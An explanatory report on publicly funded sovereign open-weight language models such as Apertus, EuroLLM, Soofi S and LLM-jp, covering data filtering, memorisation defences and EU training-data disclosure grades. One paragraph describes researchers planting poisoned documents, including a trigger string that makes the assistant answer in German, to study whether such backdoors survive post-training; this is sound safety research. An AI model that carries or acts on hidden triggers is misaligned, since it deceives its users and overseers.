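# Safety and governance choices in publicly funded sovereign open-weight language models

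## What are publicly funded sovereign open-weight models, and which exist?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Companies in the United States and China have built nearly all of the most capable ones. Since about 2023, governments, universities and public research consortia elsewhere have been training their own, and many put them online for anyone to download. Switzerland has Apertus, Japan has LLM-jp, and the European Union funds EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM. Their backers call these models sovereign, meaning that a country or region can run and control them without depending on a foreign supplier. Once someone downloads a model, its developer cannot see who runs that copy or stop anyone from altering it.

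### How a language model is made

At the core of the program sits a very long list of numbers, the *weights* (or parameters). They start out random, and training sets them. The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. Developers collect an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. Training lowers the quantity

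L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A confident wrong guess makes L large. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered L, and over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts, programming and a good deal else.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Germany's Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Training took seven weeks in spring 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips and used about 253,000 chip-hours.

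Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to converse or to refuse requests. Some public developers release their models at this stage. The EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM released its first model, which is only a base model, on 3 December 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026). In the announcement, *Prelude 9B*, OpenEuroLLM warns that the model has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability" and should not serve as a chatbot without further work. It promises that a version with that work done will follow within weeks.

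*Post-training* then turns a base model into an *instruct model*. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages for the Swiss model. The model first goes through supervised finetuning, where it learns to imitate examples of good answers to instructions. It then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. In preference training, the model sees better and worse answers to the same prompt and shifts towards the better ones. The smaller of the two Apertus models has one more stage, which trains it to follow a published charter of principles. Models mostly learn how to respond to harmful requests during post-training. A *guardrail* is a separate filter or monitor that whoever runs the model places around it, and it is not included with the weights.

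Total size can be misleading because some models route each token through only a fraction of their weights. Soofi S, for example, uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion weights per token. Such a model takes about as much compute to run as a small one, but all of its weights still have to fit in memory.

### What a developer can publish

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can release or withhold. The weights let anyone run and modify the model. The data is the text from every training stage, or a large part of it. A list of links also counts if an outsider could use it to rebuild most of the collection. The pipeline is the code for data preparation, training and evaluation, along with its documentation.

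A *closed model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, comes without its weights, data or pipeline, and users can reach it only through the company's servers. An *open-weight model* comes with at least the weights, and often nothing more, as with Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. A *fully open model* comes with all three. Zingg and colleagues put Apertus 1.5, LLM-jp and France's Lucie-7B in that class. Some publicly developed models fall in between. Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data, while the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION had open weights and data but a closed pipeline.

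People disagree about how much data "open" requires. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) defines open-source AI as weights, code and *information about* the training data. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, chose their data to be consistent with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Zingg and colleagues consider too loose about data. Droste and colleagues class Soofi S as fully open and give token counts for each source, but they describe the commercially licensed texts only in aggregate statistics. Xu and colleagues go further than the rest and count "open values" as part of openness, meaning that the principles guiding the model's behaviour are published. Even when everything is published, outsiders may not be able to confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

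### Why sovereign and open are different properties

A model can be sovereign, open, both or neither. Apertus 1.5 is both. South Korea's HyperCLOVA X THINK is sovereign but closed. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, is fully open but not sovereign, because Ai2 didn't build it to free a country from foreign suppliers. GPT-5 is neither sovereign nor open.

Zingg and colleagues explain the frequent confusion about sovereignty by dividing it into two parts. The first is control over an existing system. Open weights help a great deal with this, because a ministry that holds a copy on its own machines can inspect it, adapt it and keep using it whatever the supplier does. Access to a supplier's models can be restricted, as happened in 2026 when the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The second part is the capacity to make the next model, or to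 obtain it without one-sided dependence. Downloaded weights help little with this, because they go out of date while the chips, data centres and trained staff needed to make new models remain elsewhere.

Soofi S's developers trained it in Munich, in a data centre run by Deutsche Telekom, and they count the location as part of its sovereignty. But they used Nvidia chips and adopted Nvidia's architecture unmodified.

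A government may also want sovereignty without openness. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, that a closed model keeps intellectual property and security under state control, and that publishing pretraining data gives away any advantage a country gets from its own texts. The drawback is that the state must do all the maintenance itself.

### The main projects

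Most of the figures in the table come from the developers' own reports, including the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) and *TildeOpen-30b*, a model card from the language-technology company Tilde. The Korean entry is based on *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps up to date. The release date for Apertus 1.5 is the date the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre announced it (CSCS, 2026).

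| Model | Builder and public backing | Parameters | Training tokens | Release or report | What is open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, on Switzerland's public Alps supercomputer | 8B and 70B | 15T, then 4T more (8B) or 2T more (70B) | 24 July 2026 | Fully open | Xu and colleagues |
| EuroLLM-22B | Universities and firms in several European countries; EU funds | 22.6B | About 4T | February 2026 | Weights, code, web and instruction data | *EuroLLM-22B* |
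| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, firms and computing centres; EU co-funding | 9.1B | About 10T | 3 December 2026 | Fully open, with data for the last phase still to come; base model | OpenEuroLLM |
| TildeOpen | Tilde; European Commission funds | 30.7B | 2T | March 2026 | Weights; base model | *TildeOpen-30b* |
| Soofi S | Research institutes, universities and firms; German economy ministry | 31.6B (3.2B active) | About 27T | July 2026 | Weights, code and data, except licensed sources | Droste and colleagues |
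| LLM-jp-4 | LLM-jp, a Japanese research consortium | 8.6B, and 32.1B (3.8B active) | About 12T | October 2026 | Fully open | Liu and colleagues |
| A.X K1 | Consortium under SK Telecom; South Korean science ministry grants | 519B (33B active) | About 10T | December 2025 | Weights | CNAS |

Every model in that table started from random weights. Many other public projects start from a model that someone else has trained, which costs far less. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) traces the origins of several of these projects' models.

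| Model | Country | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| ALIA, with its smaller Salamandra relatives | Spain | Trained from scratch; the largest has 40B parameters |
| Lucie-7B, followed by Luciole | France | Trained from scratch |
| PLLuM | Poland | Wholly or partly from the French company Mistral's models |
| Latam-GPT | Chile | Meta's Llama |
| SEA-LION | Singapore | Later versions adapt Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Apertus |
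| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | Llama |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | Trained from scratch; 40B and 180B versions |
| K2-Think | United Arab Emirates | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |

Portugal's AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, belongs on the list as well.

Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index, counted 50 language-model projects by governments outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of these, 37 had published their weights, under licences ranging from permissive to restrictive, and six had said they would. Three were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch, Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use, and an administrative pilot by Vietnam's Viettel. The status of the other four was unclear.

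So open weights are the norm for public projects. The count doesn't measure whether data or code is open, though, so a project that publishes only its weights is included in the 43 alongside Apertus. The count also dates from the start of the year. By June 2026, CNAS was tracking about 63 model projects, 21 of them trained from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

### Where the boundary is unclear

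Any count of these models depends on what makes a project public. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires a documented government commitment, a material contribution (at least $250,000 for a model project with a disclosed budget) and an explicit national purpose. It excludes companies that advertise sovereignty without government backing, as well as the United States and China.

That last rule excludes OLMo, which many public developers consider the closest model to their own. Ai2, the non-profit that develops OLMo, receives public grants and publishes as much as any state project does. OLMo is a useful comparison because it resembles a public model in both respects but lacks a sovereign purpose.

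Adapted models are harder to classify. Lu and colleagues count tuning an existing open model as "building" because the government then controls the adapted weights and how they develop. Several of them work at the institutions behind SEA-LION and Apertus, so they are describing their own practice. Their reasoning seems right for sovereignty over a running system but is less convincing for questions about training data, since Poland can document every text it added to a Mistral model and still be unable to say what Mistral used. The SEA-LION version built on Apertus avoids this problem. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the team chose Apertus because it is one of few truly open models, which matters "when you need to know exactly what data was used".

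Private companies also build some of these models. Tilde is a private firm, but it trained TildeOpen with European Commission money on LUMI, a public supercomputer, so it counts as a public developer. SK Telecom led a ministry programme and took state grants but bought its own chips for A.X K1, which makes that model a borderline case. France and Germany rely more heavily on the private sector. In November 2025 they announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP for "AI-native sovereign solutions" in public administration. Lu and colleagues class that as a hybrid of buying and building. The governments control where the system runs, but the model remains a company's product.

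### What governments want from them

CNAS groups the motives into security, economic growth, culture and autonomy. Security here means protecting sensitive data and keeping access to AI for defence. Chatham House, the London policy institute, links data protection to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel US companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad.

The developers state narrower goals. The EuroLLM team wants to cover all 24 official EU languages because existing open models serve many of them badly. Tilde focuses on 19 languages with more than 165 million speakers. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers. Liu and colleagues have a scientific aim as well as a national one, because researchers who see only the finished weights cannot work out how a model's abilities and risks arise.

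These aims call for different degrees of openness. A ministry that fears losing access to a model needs the weights and hardware to run them, so a Llama derivative is enough. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better than reliance on closed ones, though still a form of dependence. A scientist who wants to trace a model's behaviour to its cause also needs the training data and code. This partly explains why university-led projects such as Apertus and LLM-jp publish the most.

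Preventing misuse is not one of the four motives on the CNAS list, but it does appear in the projects' own goals. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* includes more safety evaluations in European languages, and Xu and colleagues name responsible development under Swiss and European standards as a founding commitment.

### How far they trail the leading models

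CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) concludes that all of the sovereign models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier", meaning the most capable current models. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. By comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

The gap is harder to estimate in years. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. This is one engineer's estimate, and the developers have since improved the model. The technical reports do not resolve the size of the gap because they mostly compare the models with other open models. The EuroLLM and Soofi teams, for instance, chose only open models as baselines.

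The models fall short even by that less demanding standard. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail those that release only their weights, and Swissinfo reports that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy also finds Apertus 1.5 weaker at agentic work, where a model carries out a multi-step task on its own. Teo attributes part of the gap to openness itself, since a developer that must publish its data has to do without some of it.

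There are exceptions, mostly in tasks the developers cared about. In its developers' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 is better at following instructions than every other model, including open-weight ones. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino finetuned Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". South Korea evidently does intend to compete, as it has a 519-billion-parameter model and is aiming for third place.

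## How do public developers choose and filter their training data?

Most pretraining text comes from web pages that other organisations have already collected. The non-profit Common Crawl keeps an archive of web pages going back to 2008. Other groups clean parts of it into datasets, which public developers filter again before training. They check opt-outs and licences to avoid copyright claims, remove personal data to protect privacy, and remove abusive text so that the model produces less of it. The Swiss Apertus pipeline is a good one to follow from start to finish because the team has published its code and classifiers along with the models.

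### Opt-outs applied to old crawls

A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it refuses. Common Crawl obeys the version in place when it copies a page, but most large sites began blocking AI crawlers only from mid-2023, when years of their pages were already in the archive. The developers of the first Apertus therefore applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to crawls from 2013 onwards, as *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes.

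Because the developers could not check every site, they ranked web domains by how much text each one contributes to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two collections that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. They took the top million English domains and the top million non-English domains, and fetched the robots.txt file from every domain that still answered. If a site blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, or blocked crawlers in general, they removed all of its text, regardless of the year it was crawled. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

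If the team had no robots.txt file for a site, the rule kept the site's text. The team extended this rule to images for Apertus 1.5, whose new sources included MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their pictures. Xu and colleagues found that dropping the sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of MINT-1T, whereas keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. Nearly all of the collection therefore came from sites for which the team had no robots.txt file. Some image datasets don't record the original page, and the team notes that it couldn't apply opt-outs to them.

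Filtering by web address also misses text that has been copied to other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) searched an English collection for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appear on the *New York Times* site, which blocks AI crawlers. Filtering reduced the share of documents containing such a run from 0.354% to 0.267%. Most of the remaining matches were there because blogs and other sites had republished the articles without blocking crawlers. The researchers consider filtering by web address the most practical method available, and they are probably right.

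Opt-outs also don't change weights that already exist. Apertus 1.5 excludes sites that have opted out more recently, but its training continued from the weights of version 1.0, which had been trained on the earlier data. Requests to delete personal data or copyrighted text have the same limitation. The project, which publishes its models as swiss-ai, promises in the Apertus 1.5 model card to update its filters after such requests and to release new weights at least twice a year. It urges users to download the new weights every six months and provides no filter on the model's output. But nobody can make users replace old copies, and a new version trained from old weights may keep some of what the old version learned.

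### What respecting opt-outs costs

Companies often argue that good models need copyrighted text. Fan and colleagues tested a version of that claim by training two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on the English collection FineWeb-Edu, and the other on the same collection after the opt-outs. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, and it averages about 0.3 points lower on the other nine. Neither difference means much, because there was only one training run per condition.

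They then also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate the whole press opting out, and the average was 42.6%. Performance didn't drop on questions about recent events and political claims either, where news should help most. The likely reason is the republishing described above and the many other pages that report the same facts.

The results were different for medicine, where the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion compliant tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from medical sites that block crawlers. Adding that text raised the score on PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, so quantity may explain part of the contrast. The compliant models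 trained from scratch were also worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting statements altered to mislead.

The larger Apertus model has nearly fifty times as many parameters as these small models. Larger models retain more of the rare text they train on, so excluding opted-out text could cause a bigger loss for them, and the loss could grow as more sites opt out. All seven authors also worked on Apertus and had a stake in what the study found. The result is still evidence against the strong claim that a general-purpose model needs text from publishers who object.

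Licence checks on post-training data appear to reduce performance more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues finetuned the same half-finished 8-billion-parameter Apertus on Tulu 3, a public mix of instructions and answers, with and without the parts whose licences they considered too restrictive. Removing those parts lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, from 54% to 39%, and from 51% to 25% under stricter marking. Scores for arithmetic word problems and for avoiding common misconceptions rose slightly. The researchers accept the loss in performance for the sake of compliance.

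### Personal data and toxic text

The privacy filter is a simple set of regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of a given shape. It finds email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaces each with a neutral marker. The developers call this a best effort at a scale of hundreds of terabytes, but the patterns don't cover names, street addresses or an account of someone's illness. The team also didn't apply the filter to mathematics and code, because the patterns matched harmless strings there too often.

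To filter out toxic text, the team trained a classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The training examples came mainly from a public dataset that grades texts for prejudice about origin, gender and sexuality, religion or disability, and for violence and abuse. A text with any grade above zero counted as toxic. An existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, turned each document into a list of numbers, from which a small neural network calculated a toxicity score. The team then deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

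Removing a fixed 5% of each language's documents is easy, but that figure is unrelated to how much toxic text the language's web pages contain, so the filter will cut harmless documents in one language and leave abusive ones in another. It also covers only nine of the 1,811 languages Apertus trained on. The eight besides English account for about 53% of the documents in FineWeb-2, but they leave out Russian, the largest language in that collection, and Japanese.

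There is a bigger gap in English, because the team exempted code, mathematics and two "educational" web collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, reasoning that their publishers had already selected them strictly. Those two collections supply the English web text for the first stage of pretraining and the last two, so the English classifier mattered mainly in the middle stages. For the images and audio in Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues rely on whatever filtering the original publishers did. They used blocklists when downloading images to protect the computing centre's network, and they say this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content.

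### The Goldfish objective

A model can reproduce long passages of its training text word for word, which exposes its developer to copyright claims and may reveal private data. A guardrail could catch such output, but users of open weights can run the model without it, and further training can bring back memorised text that post-training had suppressed. So the Apertus team tried to prevent memorisation during pretraining, using a method called the Goldfish objective.

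Ordinary pretraining scores the model on every token. The Goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of the score:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here Gₜ is 1 if token t counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. A token with Gₜ = 0 stays in the text as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. If the model later starts reproducing the passage, it must predict that token without having been trained to do so, and a wrong prediction tends to make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

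The omitted tokens are chosen based on the text itself, because if they were chosen at random each time, a second copy of a passage could reveal tokens omitted from the first. A hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output, maps the preceding 50 tokens to an entry in a table of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/50, the next token is left out of the score. This excludes about 2% of tokens, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion in the first Apertus run.

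This example applies it to a short sentence, using a window of three tokens instead of 50, a threshold of 1/4, and made-up table entries. Each word counts as one token.

| Token | Three tokens before it | Table entry | Counts in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, old, bridge | Too few | None | Yes |
| over | The old bridge | 0.61 | Yes |
| the | old bridge over | 0.83 | Yes |
| river | bridge over the | 0.12 | No |
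| closed | over the river | 0.47 | Yes |
| in | the river closed | 0.90 | Yes |
| March | river closed in | 0.35 | Yes |

The model trains on eight of the nine words and skips "river" in every exact copy of the sentence. But if another website breaks the line after "over", the three tokens before "river" become "over", a line break and "the". These lead to a different table entry, perhaps 0.58, so the model trains on "river" in that copy and can learn it.

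The method protects long passages better than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 50 chance of dropping out, the probability that a passage of n tokens loses none is (1 − 1/50)ⁿ, which is about 36% for 50 tokens and about 0.004% for 500. The method therefore offers little protection for a phone number or a single sentence.

### How well it prevents memorisation

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the pretraining data. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. After training, they gave the model the first 500 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the actual next 500. Their main measure was Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated prose from the same library scores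 about 0.18 because common words recur in any text.

When the 70-billion-parameter model always chose the most probable next token, its overlap with the original text (Rouge-L) was 0.178 for passages it had never trained on and 0.188 for passages it had trained on 128 times. The model tends to repeat itself in this setting, which would lower the overlap even if it had memorized the passages. The researchers therefore repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. This produced normal, varied prose, and the scores stayed between 0.175 and 0.180.

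This test has no 70-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way for comparison. The comparison comes from smaller Llama-style models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which the team trained both ways on 83 billion tokens. Recall stayed low in all three models trained with the Goldfish objective, though it rose slightly in the largest one for the most repeated passages. The 8-billion-parameter Goldfish model matched or beat its ordinary counterpart on nearly every other task, so the method seems to reduce performance very little. Apertus 1.5 keeps the same settings.

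Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 came back largely intact, with a Rouge-L of 0.7 or more. All were from famous texts, including Keats, Shakespeare, the US Constitution and the Bible. The web holds many copies of these with different line breaks and spacing, and as in the bridge example, different tokens are hidden in each variant. Reproducing Keats does no harm, but the same could happen with other texts that people copy widely with small changes, such as song lyrics or a newspaper article republished around the world. The opt-out check also misses republished copies, so both safeguards are weak against them.

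The team also planted other material in the first Apertus's training data, to test whether a few poisoned documents can instil a behaviour that survives post-training. It added false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact, and a hundred copies of dialogues in which a particular string makes the assistant answer in German. The team chose harmless behaviours and published the documents, so anyone who builds on the model can look up what was planted.

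### Licences and company-made datasets

For Apertus 1.5, a new text source had to be public, pass a licence check and improve a small test model. The licence check ruled out datasets licensed only for non-commercial or research use, and "share-alike" datasets, which require anything made from them to carry the same licence. In the test, the new source replaced 30% of the data in the last phase of the small model's training.

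Much of the data that passed the filters comes from companies. The shares that Xu and colleagues list add up to about 65% from Hugging Face collections and about 6% from Nvidia in the first two stages of the new training. In the third stage, where developers concentrate their best data, Hugging Face's share was about 46% and Nvidia's 22%. Most of the largest remaining source, from the Swiss university EPFL, is a selection from FineWeb-2. The Swiss team can inspect all of this data, and no supplier can take it away, but the companies' choices about what counts as good text still carry over into the public model.

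Liu and colleagues, of Japan's LLM-jp team, reject any dataset if they find that its makers used a model whose terms could restrict the result, even when the dataset itself has a permissive licence. They name OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama as models with such terms. FineWeb-Edu fails this test because Hugging Face used Llama 3 to grade pages for educational value and then trained a classifier on the grades. To rebuild the dataset, the Japanese team used Alibaba's Qwen3, which has an open-source licence, to grade the same 450,000 pages. They then trained a new classifier on those grades and ran it over all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb, which took about a day and a half on 128 Nvidia H200 chips.

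Apertus 1.0 used FineWeb-Edu unchanged, and Llama models wrote some of the answers in its preference training. Its developers also deleted names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from the finetuning data, partly so that the model wouldn't misstate where it came from. Apertus and LLM-jp, both careful public projects, thus disagree on whether a model's licence also covers models trained on its output. LLM-jp's rule is legally safer and takes only a day and a half of computing to follow. LLM-jp still depends on a company, though, because Alibaba's model now does the grading.

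LLM-jp also sorts its data into five release levels. The most open level permits every use, including republication. The next two permit training of public models but not republication of the data, and the last two keep data out of public models. At every level, outsiders must be able to obtain the data or build an equivalent from public information.

That condition would exclude publishers' private archives, which other projects have turned to for text. Germany's Soofi S combines one commercially licensed corpus with datasets that Nvidia has published. In the Netherlands, the publicly funded GPT-NL project reached an agreement with news publishers in 2025 to use their articles. Licensing is the only one of these approaches in which the owner consents, but a developer usually can't republish what it has licensed, which makes the training data less open. Apertus chooses openness instead and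 uses no paywalled or closed sources.

### Dangerous technical knowledge

Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that keeping dangerous information from a determined user has to begin with filtering the data before pretraining, because anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals. But the measures they list are the opt-outs, the removal of personal data and the toxicity filter, none of which targets instructions for making a weapon or writing malicious software. The toxicity classifiers learned from examples of prejudice and abuse, so they would probably give a low score to a dispassionate account of how to grow a pathogen.

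Xu and colleagues describe the same safeguards for the text in Apertus 1.5. The selection criteria for LLM-jp-4 concern law, licences and reproducibility. Both teams favour pages that a classifier rates as educational, which if anything raises the share of technical material. The opt-outs removed content from some biomedical publishers, but only because those publishers block crawlers.

Filtering out dangerous biology would remove some of the literature that hospitals and universities need, and the medical results suggest that cutting a field's best sources makes a model worse at that field. These are reasons to make the filter narrow rather than to have none, and researchers have tested narrow filters as a protection against later tampering. The Apertus team's own reasoning about removable refusals supports trying one.

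## How much do they disclose about the data, and can outsiders check it?

The Apertus team published its filters, so anyone can read the code and object to what it removes. Most AI companies reveal far less about their data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had written about the training data of their newest models, and no passage is longer than three sentences. The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data on a standard form. Universities and companies fill in the same form, so readers can compare their disclosures.

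### How the grades work

On the six-page form, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives the rough amount of text, images and other data. It then lists its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, and synthetic or other data. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, publishes grades for the completed forms in its online index, *GPAI Training Transparency* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. It consists of 242 questions about the form, each testing one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, and accessibility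 and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade.

For example, naming the model's provider counts towards a form's transparency, while giving a name that a reader could trace to a particular organisation counts towards its usefulness. A form can therefore contain plenty of information and still not help a newspaper find out whether a model was trained on its articles.

The percentage behind each grade is

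score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the mark for question i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The sums cover only the questions that apply to the model. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the researchers set the weights by judging how important each piece of information is. A score of 95 earns an A+, 90 an A, 80 a B+, 60 a C+, 50 a C and 40 a D+.

The graders assume the developer's answers are correct unless the answers contradict each other, so a form can get an A even if the data differs from what the form describes.

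A single answer can also change a grade a lot. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an August assessment, gave the new Swiss model 54% for transparency (a C) and 61% for usefulness (a C+). Version 1.0 had scored 93% and 97%. The two versions' forms scored about the same in every section except the one on crawled websites. In that section, the Apertus 1.5 team declared that it used crawlers but gave no details, and scored 2% for transparency and 0% for usefulness. The Lab has since raised the model's overall grades to B+ and A+.

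### Who gets the good grades

The Lab has found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also lists 46 models, all from companies, that appear to need a summary but don't seem to have one. The table gives the current grades for a selection of models.

| Model | Developer | Training data | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias, a private company | Published | A+ | A+ |
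| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Published | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France, with public backing | Published | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | Published | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, a private company | Nearly all published | B+ | B+ |
| PLLuM 12B base | Polish digital ministry | Incomplete, as PLLuM builds on Mistral's models | B+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia, a private company | Mostly published | B | C+ |
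| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, a private company | Not published | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, a private company | Not published | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, a private company | Not published | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, a private company | Not published | D+ | D+ |

No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has a grade above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reports that, as of August, most companies had said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the form is meant to include them. Mistral had also left out the names of its crawlers, which site owners need in order to block them.

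The Apertus form has smaller faults. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) criticizes it for describing the content too generally, as public text mainly from the web, and for not saying which EU languages it covers. But it gives the form's list of public datasets full marks.

### Public money or open data?

Nearly all the models at the top of the table have published training data, whoever paid for them. The grades don't establish that public developers disclose more than companies, because Pleias, a small private company, has the highest grades in the index, and Hugging Face does better on usefulness than the Polish ministry. Publishing only the weights doesn't seem to help, since Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V4 are open-weight models and do about as badly as the closed ones.

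Open data would lead to better forms because a developer that trained on public datasets can copy their names into the form without revealing anything secret. A company that used contested text has a reason to be vague. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the Lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which sites it had scraped. Zingg and colleagues point out that publishing a dataset gives copyright owners proof that a developer used their work, and that the fear of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less. The Open Future analysts suspect another motive, which is that complete forms would show that the big companies all train on more or less the same public web.

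Open data fits the grades better than public funding does, but it doesn't fully explain them. Nvidia publishes most of its data for Nemotron 3 and gets only a B and a C+, while Bria AI, a company that trains its image models on licensed pictures, gets the same grades as Apertus 1.5. The sample of publicly funded models is also tiny. Apertus, Luciole and PLLuM have grades, but EuroLLM, TildeOpen and Soofi S aren't in the index. Luciole isn't purely public either, since *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists a company, LINAGORA, as the founding partner of OpenLLM France. Public funding may matter mainly because it pays for teams that want to publish their data.

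*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, but no public developers, on their openness about data, computing power, risks, use and other matters. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. Training data was among the topics on which companies revealed least. Among companies with open-weight flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

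IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can be very open, but these scores can't show whether public developers do better than companies. A high score also doesn't guarantee a completed EU form. The AI Accountability Lab couldn't find completed forms for four of IBM's Granite models.

### Published, listed or only described

Even a perfect disclosure form only describes the data. Outsiders need the text itself to search it or train on it again, and developers that call their data open differ in how much of it they provide.

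Publishing the full text in a fixed version is the most useful option for outsiders. Schlag (2026) says in a presentation that Apertus uses only public, versioned data. Outsiders can then download the same version the developers used. The OSAI Index, a separate index of open models, has an *Apertus* entry that links to the pretraining and finetuning datasets for version 1.0 and to the lists of websites the team excluded.

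Some developers publish pointers, such as web addresses, instead of the data itself because they lack the right to republish the text or the space to store it. Zingg and colleagues count precise pointers as open data but consider them weaker than the data itself. Pages change or disappear, and licences change. A collection of books disappeared from the public dataset RedPajama, and the owners of a Finnish news collection changed its licence after a model had been trained on it. Whoever controls an address can also replace the page with something harmful before the next developer downloads it.

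Germany's Soofi S was trained partly on licensed text that its developers can describe but not share. The text comes from Genios, an archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, dated 2010 to 2025. It made up 1.3% of the data for the first and largest training phase. Droste and colleagues say that every other source is publicly obtainable, so outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the mixture. They acknowledge that Soofi S fails the stricter definitions of open data because of the licensed text.

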